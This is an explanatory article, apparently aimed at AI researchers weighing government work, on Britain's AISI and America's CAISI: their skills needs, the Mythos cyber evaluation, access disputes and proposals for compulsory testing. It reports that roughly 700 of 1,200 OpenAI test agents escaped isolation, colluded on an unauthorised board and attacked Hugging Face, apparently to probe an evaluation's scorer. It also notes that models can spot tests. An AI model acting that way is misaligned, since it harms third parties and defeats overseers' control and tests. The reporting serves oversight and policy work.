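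IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a minimal version of its work and $84 million to do everything the AI Action Plan assigned to it. The President asked Congress for $27 million for 2027. IFP campaigns for a larger CAISI, so its higher figure is best read as an advocate's estimate, though it is close to what Britain already spends. IFP also calculates that the United States would need to spend $850 million to match Britain's share of total government spending. This comparison is less useful because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

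Money explains only part of the gap between the two bodies. CAISI employs highly regarded researchers, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models with human intentions. But Transformer, whose main funder is the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that the US government has sidelined the centre. AISI has closer links to people with power. Leung advised the Prime Minister on AI while she was AISI's chief technology officer. In September 2026 the government made her the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

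### What a technical adviser did there

Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to join AISI as a research director in April 2024 and later became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) describes a job that combined research with policy advice. At first, about 80% of his technical advice concerned safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The other 20% ranged from statistics to forecasts of AI progress. By the end, he spent 80% of his advisory time across most of AISI's research teams and 20% on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend.

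In Irving's first few days, colleagues asked him to check the wording of the Seoul commitments, which 16 AI companies made at an international summit in May 2024. Each company agreed to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The technical wording matters because, for example, a company that measures the risk with its safeguards on may get the opposite answer from one that measures it with them off. Irving says he was there to make sure the technical details were right. He doesn't say which words he changed, so his account is better evidence that officials consulted him than that he altered the result.

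Some of his favourite meetings brought together specialists in machine learning, law, policy and the civil service to work out how the government should deal with AI. He says he often saw technical reasoning influence important decisions, though much of this happened in private. He also says bureaucratic obstacles became less of a problem, because teams that were given unusual freedom and produced results tended to get more freedom.

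Irving also changed his mind about research outside AI companies. When he left DeepMind to advise on policy, he thought he was giving up technical safety research, since most of the research he valued seemed to fit better inside a company with access to the newest models. He now calls this "a bad take". Some work needs a company's resources, such as experiments that use full-scale training or examine the inner workings of the most advanced models. But he thinks company researchers come to see this work as the most important part of the field, partly through groupthink, and so consider too few approaches. Independent organisations could try the others. He therefore values AISI both as part of the government and as an independent research organisation.

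His account is friendly to AISI. He is leaving for family reasons, will keep advising the institute and invites readers to apply for his job. He is therefore a good source on what the work involves but a weaker one on how much it achieved. His change of mind about independent research is more convincing because he admits a mistake. However, he is also about to start a non-profit that will do such research.

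### Skills that carry over

Government job descriptions list many skills that AI researchers already have. In government, though, someone will use their results to make a decision, often without reading the research behind them.

Designing evaluations is the skill that most obviously carries over. CAISI wants staff who can build tests of models' ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons, and has advertised separately for someone to test AI models trained on biological data. Officials also need people who can read test results critically. A low score may reflect a poor set-up, because a model can do much better when engineers give it suitable software and tools. IFP notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave AP the example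 of an AI agent that books a flight. The agent may make a serious mistake on the way to a correct booking, and a test that checks only the booking would miss it.

Evaluation skills are also useful outside national security. CAISI has sought a scientist to study how AI systems perform in businesses, federal agencies and other organisations. This is one of the few technical openings there for researchers who study both AI and the people who use it.

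Threat modelling means working out who or what could cause harm, through which steps, and where someone could stop it. Officials need this to decide which tests to commission. When AISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, it advertised for someone to lead tests of abilities that might come before a loss of control, such as a model copying itself to other computers. Irving contrasts this work with testing protection against biological weapons, where companies broadly agree on how a person might misuse a model to make a weapon and already have defences, so AISI can attack those defences and report what gets through. There was no such agreement about loss of control, and no company had defences when AISI began its research on controlling AI systems, so one team had to invent defences for another to attack. Irving says OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring of this kind.

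Forecasting helps governments plan, since budgets and laws take effect long after someone drafts them. For example, the President requested $27 million for CAISI before the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two models that were much better at cyberattacks than earlier ones. A good forecaster might have persuaded budget officials to plan for such models, even without being able to give the exact date. CAISI asks applicants to track indicators of AI progress and analyse trends in its development.

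Officials need statistics to judge how far to trust a test result. Suppose a model completes a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result, runs from about 7% to 65%. If the model succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, the range narrows to about 21% to 40%. Ten failures in a row don't prove that a model can't do a task, because a model with a true success rate of 25% would still fail all ten attempts about 6% of the time. A statistician can explain this to a minister and prevent a false announcement.

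Knowledge of hardware is useful for export controls and for laws that apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. California's SB 1047 used a threshold of 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations per second in a number format that companies often use for training, and in practice might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, about 29,000 chips would take 100 days to reach the threshold. An official who can do this calculation can estimate how many companies the law covers. It also helps to know that fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how a finished model behaves, can remove safeguards for a small fraction of the cost of the original training. A rule based only on the original training run might miss this change.

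Security specialists have an even more direct route into government. CAISI has a team that looks for weaknesses in AI agents and writes guidance on protecting them, so someone who has spent years breaking into software can do similar work there.

Nearly all these jobs require clear writing. NIST asks CAISI's research scientists to explain complex ideas to audiences with and without technical training. For a job on technical guidelines, CAISI wanted someone who could take a document from first draft to publication, negotiate over technical points and present ideas persuasively. Writing papers and responding to reviewers is good practice for this, but researchers are less used to writing for people who will read only one page and have no appendix to consult.

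### What newcomers have to learn

Neither AISI nor CAISI can order a company to fix a dangerous weakness in a model, so a researcher who joins government has to learn who holds which powers and what evidence those people need before they can use them. In 2026, for example, the US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models through export controls, a power that belongs to a different part of the Commerce Department from CAISI. CAISI had apparently tested a model only days before Anthropic took it offline, but Transformer found that the tests had little influence on what happened.

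In Congress, a law that authorises $100 million for an agency only permits the spending, and the agency gets nothing until a separate appropriations law provides the money. One draft bill would have authorised $100 million for CAISI. Some members of the House Science Committee tried to put a larger sum into another bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, but a procedural rule limited them to $20 million, a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, according to two people who spoke to Transformer. An adviser who understood the need for money but didn't know about the ceiling would have wasted time arguing for more than the bill could include.

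Officials also have to get text past other departments before it reaches a decision-maker, a process called clearance. In Britain, ministers usually write to colleagues for agreement on policies that affect more than one department. In Washington, the Office of Management and Budget circulates draft bills and testimony to interested agencies. Each can object, and the author has to decide which objections to accept. The discussions about Mythos involved the Treasury Secretary, the Commerce Secretary, the National Cyber Director and several White House staff, so even a technically perfect paper from CAISI would have been one contribution among many.

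Political judgement is harder to learn from outside government. It includes knowing which arguments a minister can make in public and how an opponent might use a careless sentence. American officials also have to consider their own political records. 80,000 Hours warns that a past donation to one party can rule someone out of jobs with the other, and that when a researcher ties AI safety to one political camp, opponents can dismiss it more easily.

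An expert's former employer can matter as much as their political party when they join government. In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher with an excellent technical record by most accounts, lost the job of leading CAISI within days of starting. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. The Washington Post instead reported, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, that the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the administration.

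Deadlines are the other big change. Academic researchers can usually wait for another experiment, but officials often have to advise on whatever evidence exists that day. Irving had to comment on the Seoul text almost as soon as he arrived, with the summit only weeks away. AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. In a three- or four-page paper, advisers can say how confident they are and what would change their advice, but they can't describe every uncertainty. If researchers wait for complete evidence before giving a view, someone less careful will already have given one.

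### The costs of joining

A Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint says that AISI staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, and that many of them privately worry about new AI systems and want more government intervention. AISI publishes a good deal of research but shares much of its work only with particular government agencies and companies. It has sound reasons, since a report on how to get weapons instructions out of a model would help people trying to build weapons. But a researcher who joins may learn something alarming and be unable to tell the public.

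In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, Transformer reported. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports of the order (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). AP found that the centre was still not publishing the assessments in November. Researchers who had joined partly to inform the public were now writing only for readers inside the government.

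Turnover has also been severe. Chris Fall, who took over CAISI after Burns, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since. By October the government had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which summarises a report by The Information. Critics told AP that the move could let politicians alter or suppress findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, because working closer to the President gives officials more influence but less independence.

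Less senior jobs can be insecure too. CAISI may put a new recruit on trial for a year, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person serves the public interest. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lost about a third of its workforce in the first months of Trump's second term. Replacing those people is taking much longer, and by September 2026 about 250 prospective recruits were waiting for security clearance.

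AISI has been steadier. It was founded under a Conservative government, continued through Labour's victory in 2024 and a later change of prime minister, and now has more money, though its leaders have changed. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) sign *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as AISI's directors, and Henry de Zoete had earlier advised the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak on AI. In Washington, someone who had advised one party's leader would be unlikely to run a comparable office under the other party.

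Every researcher who joins a government body also leaves the group of people who can criticise it freely. This loss matters more in AI than in most fields, because so few people outside the companies that make frontier models understand them. Governments can reduce this loss by recruiting from those companies, as AISI often does, or by hiring for fixed terms so that people return to outside research. Irving's new non-profit will add another independent organisation. But former officials usually must still protect confidential information, and many hope to work with government again.

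An office with little power poses a related risk. 80,000 Hours warns that people in government can give the impression that someone is managing the risks when nobody is. The presence of well-known researchers at CAISI may reassure the public even if decision-makers ignore them, and those researchers are badly placed to correct the impression. Two former officials who told AP about CAISI's new reporting arrangements asked not to be named because they feared repercussions for the staff still there.

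## Testing models and investigating incidents for governments

AISI and CAISI recruit most of their technical staff to test models or improve the tests. Officials need this work because the company that makes a frontier model knows it best but also wants to sell it, and few people outside the company can check its claims. Non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research also run tests. In the summer of 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents.

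### From access to advice

Testers first need access to the model. Anyone can test a released model as a customer, but governments want results earlier, while the company can still add safeguards or delay the release. AISI gets this early access under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express. Such an agreement has to settle which version the testers get, how long they have, whether the safeguards are on and what the testers may publish. Testing with the safeguards on shows how well the company can prevent misuse, while testing with them off shows what the model could do for someone who bypassed them.

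Officials and testers choose which threat to study, and this choice limits the advice that testing can provide. When the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers who want evidence about unfair decisions in public services therefore have to look elsewhere, for example to the Ada Lovelace Institute.

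The testers turn the threat into tasks they can score. For cyberattacks, they often use "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. A cyber range is harder because the model must complete a long series of steps across a simulated network. AISI runs its tests on Inspect, software it wrote and gives away. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators also use Inspect, which makes it easier for one team to repeat another's work.

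To interpret a score, testers compare it with the scores of earlier models and human specialists, and consider what the test left out. They then brief officials, often in more detail than they can safely publish, and tell the developer about weaknesses it should fix. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in this way. Any publication comes last. When a government keeps a result private, as the US government has done with CAISI's assessments since June 2026, outsiders can't judge whether it responded sensibly.

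### What officials can learn from a result

When a model completes a task, officials learn that it can do that task, at least under the test conditions. A failure may only reflect a poor set-up or too few attempts, so they should read most results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. They can also use results to compare models if the testers gave each model the same tasks and a similar amount of computing.

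A test can't show officials how much harm a model will cause, because that also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get it, and how well their targets defend themselves. Intelligence agencies and security firms know more about these questions than model testers do. Test results alone also can't determine whether to restrict a model. A model that helps criminals find flaws in software can help the people who repair that software find the same flaws, and a minister has to weigh one use against the other.

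Tests of a model's behaviour, such as whether it deceives its users, are harder to interpret than tests of its abilities. Researchers have found that some models can tell a test from ordinary use, so their good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that they will behave well outside it.

### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find weaknesses in "every major operating system and every major web browser". It withheld the model from general release and gave access to selected organisations, including AISI. Some people suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating, so an outside test was useful whether or not it supported the company's claim.

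The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covered both kinds of test. Mythos succeeded in 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, taking control of the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts.

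The number of steps explains why this result attracted more attention than the 73%. If every step had the same, independent chance of success and the model couldn't retry, a 90% chance at each step would let it complete all 32 about 3% of the time. To finish 30% of the time, it would need about a 96% chance at each step. Real attackers can retry, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase the chance of finishing.

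AISI acknowledged that its simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring. A company with staff watching for intruders might have stopped the attack early. The evaluation is therefore evidence about weakly defended networks and doesn't show how the model would do against a well-defended one, such as a bank's.

On 15 April, two days after AISI published the result, Britain's technology secretary and security minister used it in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They warned that new models could do work that once required rare expertise, and set out how companies should protect themselves. As the law firm Wiggin noted, they cited AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any previous model. Richard Horne, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, urged organisations to raise their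 basic level of security in a separate letter to the Financial Times, according to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026).

This was an instrumental use of research, because the ministers cited the finding and said what they wanted companies to do about it. But their letter was only advice, and they might have written a similar one without AISI, since Anthropic's announcement had already received wide publicity. AISI's work let them cite a government test instead of a company's description of its own product.

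The evaluation also interested other governments. In late April Kendall said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI, and that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that in July Britain would publish best practice for evaluating models.

AISI tested a newer version of Mythos in May. The model completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three successes to six on the 32-step attack could be chance, because two models with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes in about 26% of such comparisons. The first success on the second range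 is better evidence of improvement. The ministers' letter was only a month old at the time of the retest, which shows how quickly a result can go out of date.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later reviewed the public evidence on Mythos. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber tests and had launched without leading to a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to predictions of immediate disaster, but it doesn't contradict AISI's result, which was about what the model could do in a simulation. Safeguards or better defences could also explain why no catastrophe followed.

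### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 an evaluation itself caused harm when agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber ability broke into Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

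OpenAI published that report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs the same day. Redwood, based in California, studies how developers can stay in control of AI systems they cannot fully trust.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) described how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

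The size of the group matters most for policy. A developer's safety plan may consider only what one agent could do if it escaped its restrictions, and such a plan would have missed hundreds of agents working together. Officials who write rules on containing AI systems now have a documented reason to ask companies about groups of agents. A year earlier, with much less evidence, IAPS had asked the US government to fund research on how multiple agents interact.

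Investigators needed records from inside OpenAI's systems to count messages and study the agents' reasoning. Neither METR nor Redwood has the legal power to demand such records, so both depended on what the company let them see. An outside team in that position can check whether the records agree with one another and with what the victim observed, but it cannot be sure that they are complete.

METR's finding about the purpose of the attack is also less certain than its counts. Investigators can read the reasoning that agents write as they work, but research has shown that this text doesn't always reflect what led a model to act. METR's wording allowed for this doubt. An official drafting a rule could rely on the number of agents, but should be more careful about assuming a particular motive.

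Accident investigators in other industries have more power. The US National Transportation Safety Board can secure the wreckage of an aircraft and compel witnesses to give evidence, whether or not the manufacturer agrees. A UK parliamentary committee wrote to the British government to ask what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face attack, and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The EU's AI Office does have the power to demand information, which it used in its October inquiry.

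### AISI's dispute over new American models

AISI can't compel a company to share a model without new legislation. Its access to models began with personal contacts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that AI's abilities were accelerating.

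The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in September 2026. Early that month, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, the week before, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. But AISI confirmed part of the story in a letter published that month, which said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

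On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the testers regained access after 17 days. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

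He didn't name all the models, so it's unclear whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. If it had, it waited longer than 17 days for that model, because the Financial Times story came about two weeks before Politico's. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to models more generally. Narayan said he was confident that testing would continue, but that a country that depends on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

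A British law could require companies to submit a model before selling it in Britain. That would strengthen AISI's position with the companies, but a company could launch later in Britain instead. The US government could also still stop the company from sending the model abroad, and it had already used export controls on Anthropic's models that year. AISI therefore needs both the developers and the US government to cooperate, which British legislation can't guarantee.

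AISI also has reason to be careful about what it says in public, because a company that dislikes its conclusions can refuse access to the next model. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. AISI has nonetheless published results that developers might have preferred to keep quiet, such as successful attacks on their safeguards.

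Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to do more work that doesn't depend on early access. For example, it could help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, and the national accreditation service could certify them. AISI could also study ways to verify what AI companies and their agents are doing. These are reasonable uses of the institute's skills, but neither would replace early access if a minister needs to know within days what a new model can do.

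### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors sent Andy Burnham a letter about the use of AI to develop more AI. The letter is a rare public example of technical advice to a head of government. It is four pages long, about the usual length of a British paper for ministers. Burnham asked AISI to publish it the next day.

De Zoete and Burnikell told him that "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". They believed AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they "remain highly uncertain". They also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global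 action*.

AISI drew on three years of its own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported some of the figures. In August, Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year.

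AISI acknowledged that much of this evidence comes from the companies' own estimates. Anthropic, for instance, used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26%. The figures also measure how much work the agents do, not how much faster research advances. De Zoete and Burnikell gave reasons progress might slow, including shortages of computing power and training data, and models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results.

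The companies' figures matter because tests before release miss some risks. Companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before the public can, and may never release some of them. If those models help build the next generation, officials could learn about an important advance long after it happened. Companies may also have to use AI to check other AI's work when there is more code than people can review, and mistakes could then pass into later models.

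The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains what developers could do and what evidence would help governments follow the trend. It is less alarming than some of the news coverage. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and full automation remains uncertain.

When Burnham read the main conclusion to a committee of MPs on 30 November, he kept its most important qualification, "though remain highly uncertain", despite Newport's fear that advice becomes distorted each time someone passes it on. The press release from Burnham's office was less careful, quoting him as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

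In the same release, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. He also planned to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wanted people to remain in control of AI, developers to be open about risks, independent experts to check how developers manage those risks, and bad actors to have no access to the technology.

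The letter probably influenced these plans, though AISI wasn't Burnham's only source. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter. Britain would also need other governments to agree, and President Trump had said in September that the only "guardrail" AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

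AISI's next step was to publish draft standards on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management. The standards would be voluntary. Unless a government gave them legal force, AISI could check compliance only at companies that gave it access.

### Proposals to make outside testing compulsory

Many American groups want the law to require the access that companies now give voluntarily. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Encode, Consumer Reports and others asked the Senate to require independent audits of advanced models. They welcomed companies' recent promises to be more open, but objected that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They also asked Congress to leave states free to set stricter rules.

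States have found it difficult to set up outside assessment of AI models. California's legislature removed annual audits from SB 53 before passing it. Other bills on outside assessment include California's SB 813 and AB 1405 and Illinois's SB 315. The 2025 version of SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let California's Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer with a certified model would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm the model caused. The Attorney General could have withdrawn approval from a body that lost its independence from the AI industry.

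This approach gives companies a reason to cooperate without a direct order, but certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient. The Attorney General's power to withdraw approval was meant to prevent this, but to use it well, the state would need staff who could recognise a poor test.

The 2025 version of AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, required AI auditors to enrol with the state and gave the public a way to report their misconduct. A register doesn't oblige developers to hire an auditor, so it would be most useful alongside a law that requires audits.

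The table compares these two bills with the other main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Does it bind developers? | Who chooses the tester |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's access agreements | No | The government, which does the testing itself |
| Embedded evaluators | No, the companies made pledges | No common rule |
| White House accord | No | The company hires an auditor |
| SB 813, 2025 version | No, but certification brings a legal benefit | The developer, from bodies the state approves |
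| AB 1405, 2025 version | No, it would regulate auditors | The bill would not decide this |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act does; signing the code is optional | The developer, subject to the code's tests of independence and skill |

The EU comes closest to a general requirement for outside evaluations, because companies that sign the code need them for their riskiest models. The AI Office can also test models itself, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on evaluators that developers choose.

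Embedded evaluators would work inside a company while it develops a model, and could see the internal use that worries AISI. Amodei proposed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, and committed Anthropic to them. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same. But there is still no agreement on basic standards for independent evaluation, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). An evaluator's independence will depend on who pays, what the evaluator may tell the government or the public, and whether the company can end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding.

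OpenAI has also suggested international technical standards, which AISI and similar institutes would help write. National governments could then decide whether to put the standards into law. OpenAI said the framework was not meant as a system of licences or compulsory testing before release. The proposal could still help regulators, because a law that requires testing needs an agreed method.

The White House accord covers more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed it with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

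Auditors hired by the companies they audit need rules to keep them honest. Since 2002, US law has required independent directors, not managers, to appoint the financial auditor of a company listed on a stock exchange, and an oversight board inspects the auditors' work. The accord borrows from this system in calling for an independent committee of the company's board to review compliance, but it has no equivalent of the oversight board.

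At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord sets no legal penalty for missing these dates.

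## From a research idea to a rule that can be carried out

A law that made outside testing of AI models compulsory would need an agency to run it, tests that give reliable answers and a legislator willing to introduce it. Many research proposals lack at least one of these. Some don't say who must act, under which legal power or with what money. Others rely on a technique that doesn't work yet. A proposal can also be detailed and feasible but have no minister or legislator willing to put time and reputation into it. It helps to know which of these is missing, because missing detail can be fixed by better drafting, while an unreliable test needs more research and finding a sponsor means persuading politicians.

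### Newport's policy-writing competition

James Newport, the former Treasury official who divides a government decision into eight stages, thinks the usual fault is missing detail. He describes much AI safety policy work as a review of technical risks, followed by general suggestions that avoid the hardest questions about carrying them out. This work stops at the first two stages, where people outside government notice an issue and publicise it. Newport says he has had more success going straight to the later stages with finished advice or draft legislation, in the form officials would use themselves. This gives fewer people a chance to misunderstand the idea and leaves less work for an understaffed department.

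He reduces policy advice to predictions of what is likely to happen and how much a particular intervention would change that likelihood. Reports rarely state either prediction, so a minister may accept a recommendation but expect a quite different result from the one the writer expects.

In February 2026 the Swift Centre, which Newport directs, opened a competition to try this approach. Its forecasters made predictions on five subjects, mostly for the next 18 to 24 months: the abilities of AI agents, jobs in British finance and IT, a possible crash in AI investment, autonomous weapons, and biological threats. Each entrant chose one forecast and used the Swift Centre's four-page template to advise a particular political leader.

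The competition drew 29 entries. Judges with experience in energy, defence, international affairs and AI policy graded them. One entry advised India on its exposure to a crash in the market for AI chips. Newport planned to take the best entries to decision-makers, but no government is publicly known to have acted on any of them.

The competition gave newcomers useful practice, but it can't show whether the short format works better than an ordinary report, because nobody sent both kinds to similar officials and compared the responses. Newport's success may also be partly due to his years in the civil service. He argues that think tanks' influence, too, depends more on their closeness to power than on the quality of their reports. The Centre for Policy Studies in London, for example, has written the same kind of report for years but has more influence when its friends in the Conservative Party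 are in government. If he is right, a four-page paper from someone officials don't know might do little better than a 50-page one.

### Three researchers for every advocate

Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, argued in 2025 that too few people were taking proposals to decision-makers. He estimated that the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time staff researching AI governance and 55.75 doing advocacy, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

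He compared the field to a building site, where one surveyor is very useful to a thousand builders, but five surveyors and one carpenter won't produce many houses. In his view, a paper on general considerations helps people who comment on proposals. Their comments help people who draft bills, and the drafts help advocates, who try to persuade legislators. With so few advocates, this process will probably stop before the paper affects any law.

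Green-Lowe counted people by going through organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He sorted them by job title and divided managers and support staff between researchers and advocates. He left out technical safety researchers, government employees and most professors, as well as his own ten staff, because he expected to run out of money. Counting his staff as advocates would have lowered the ratio to about 3.1, and also counting 22 people at Epoch AI as researchers would have raised it again to 3.4. These choices make little difference to his argument.

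Green-Lowe's use of job titles is a bigger weakness, because many researchers also brief officials. He allowed for this by assuming that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as full-time advocates, which still left a ratio of nearly three to one. If they spend a quarter of their time on it, the same method gives just under two to one, but nobody has measured the true share. He kept the list of names private because some organisations prefer a low profile, though he offered to show it to people with a specific reason to see it.

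The figure has spread anyway. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie repeats it without a new count in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs policymakers, so both men had an interest in showing that advocacy needs more support.

### Eleven orphaned policies

Green-Lowe also listed 11 "orphaned" policies, ideas that researchers had published but, as far as he knew, nobody had developed enough for a decision-maker to adopt. One would require AI developers to carry insurance. The law would have to specify the minimum coverage, the maximum deductible, which harms must be insured, and who pays if one enormous claim bankrupts the insurer. Another would protect companies from antitrust prosecution when they meet to agree on safety standards. This needs little more than a letter for the responsible official to sign, but Green-Lowe knew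 of no one who had drafted it.

He wanted researchers to give specific names and numbers. For example, a paper might say that the Department of Energy should hire three full-time staff to collect and analyse annual reports on where every Nvidia A100 and H100 chip is, rather than saying only that the government could require owners of advanced chips to register them. He praised a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists for an early warning system for AI, which set out the system's budget, staff numbers, place within government and work, step by step.

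A reader of the list objected that most ideas should be dropped, because some that look promising turn out to be impractical or harmful. This reader thought only about four of the 11 were clearly good. Green-Lowe replied that he didn't mind if the field proposed five or ten times as many ideas as it drafted, but he did object to it spending far more time on proposing than on drafting. The distinction is reasonable, but his staff count can't support it, because someone who drafts bills under the title of "policy analyst" is counted as a researcher.

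Three of the orphans have since gone different ways.

In 2024, Lawfare and the Brookings Institution published a proposal for a hotline that the US and Chinese governments could use during an AI incident. Green-Lowe said that the proposal still needed to settle who would staff the line, which incidents would justify a call, how an operator would recognise a deepfake, and what the United States should do if China didn't answer. The two countries' defence ministries agreed to set up a military hotline in 2008, so he was wrong to suggest that they seemed to lack even a basic one. But his last question applies to that line too, since China declined a call between the two defence chiefs in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

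The idea gained presidential backing in September 2026. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, Axios reported. The next exchange was due by November. To run the channel, officials must decide who answers it overnight and what that person may disclose, details the presidents didn't need to settle before announcing it. The agreement doesn't show that the 2024 proposal had any effect, because a series of dangerous incidents in the summer of 2026 had given both governments their own reason to talk.

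The US AI Action Plan supported exploring location checks on chips. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the Senate, would have required these checks on export-controlled chips within six months of becoming law. Green-Lowe's group endorsed the bill but said it was not clear how the checks would work.

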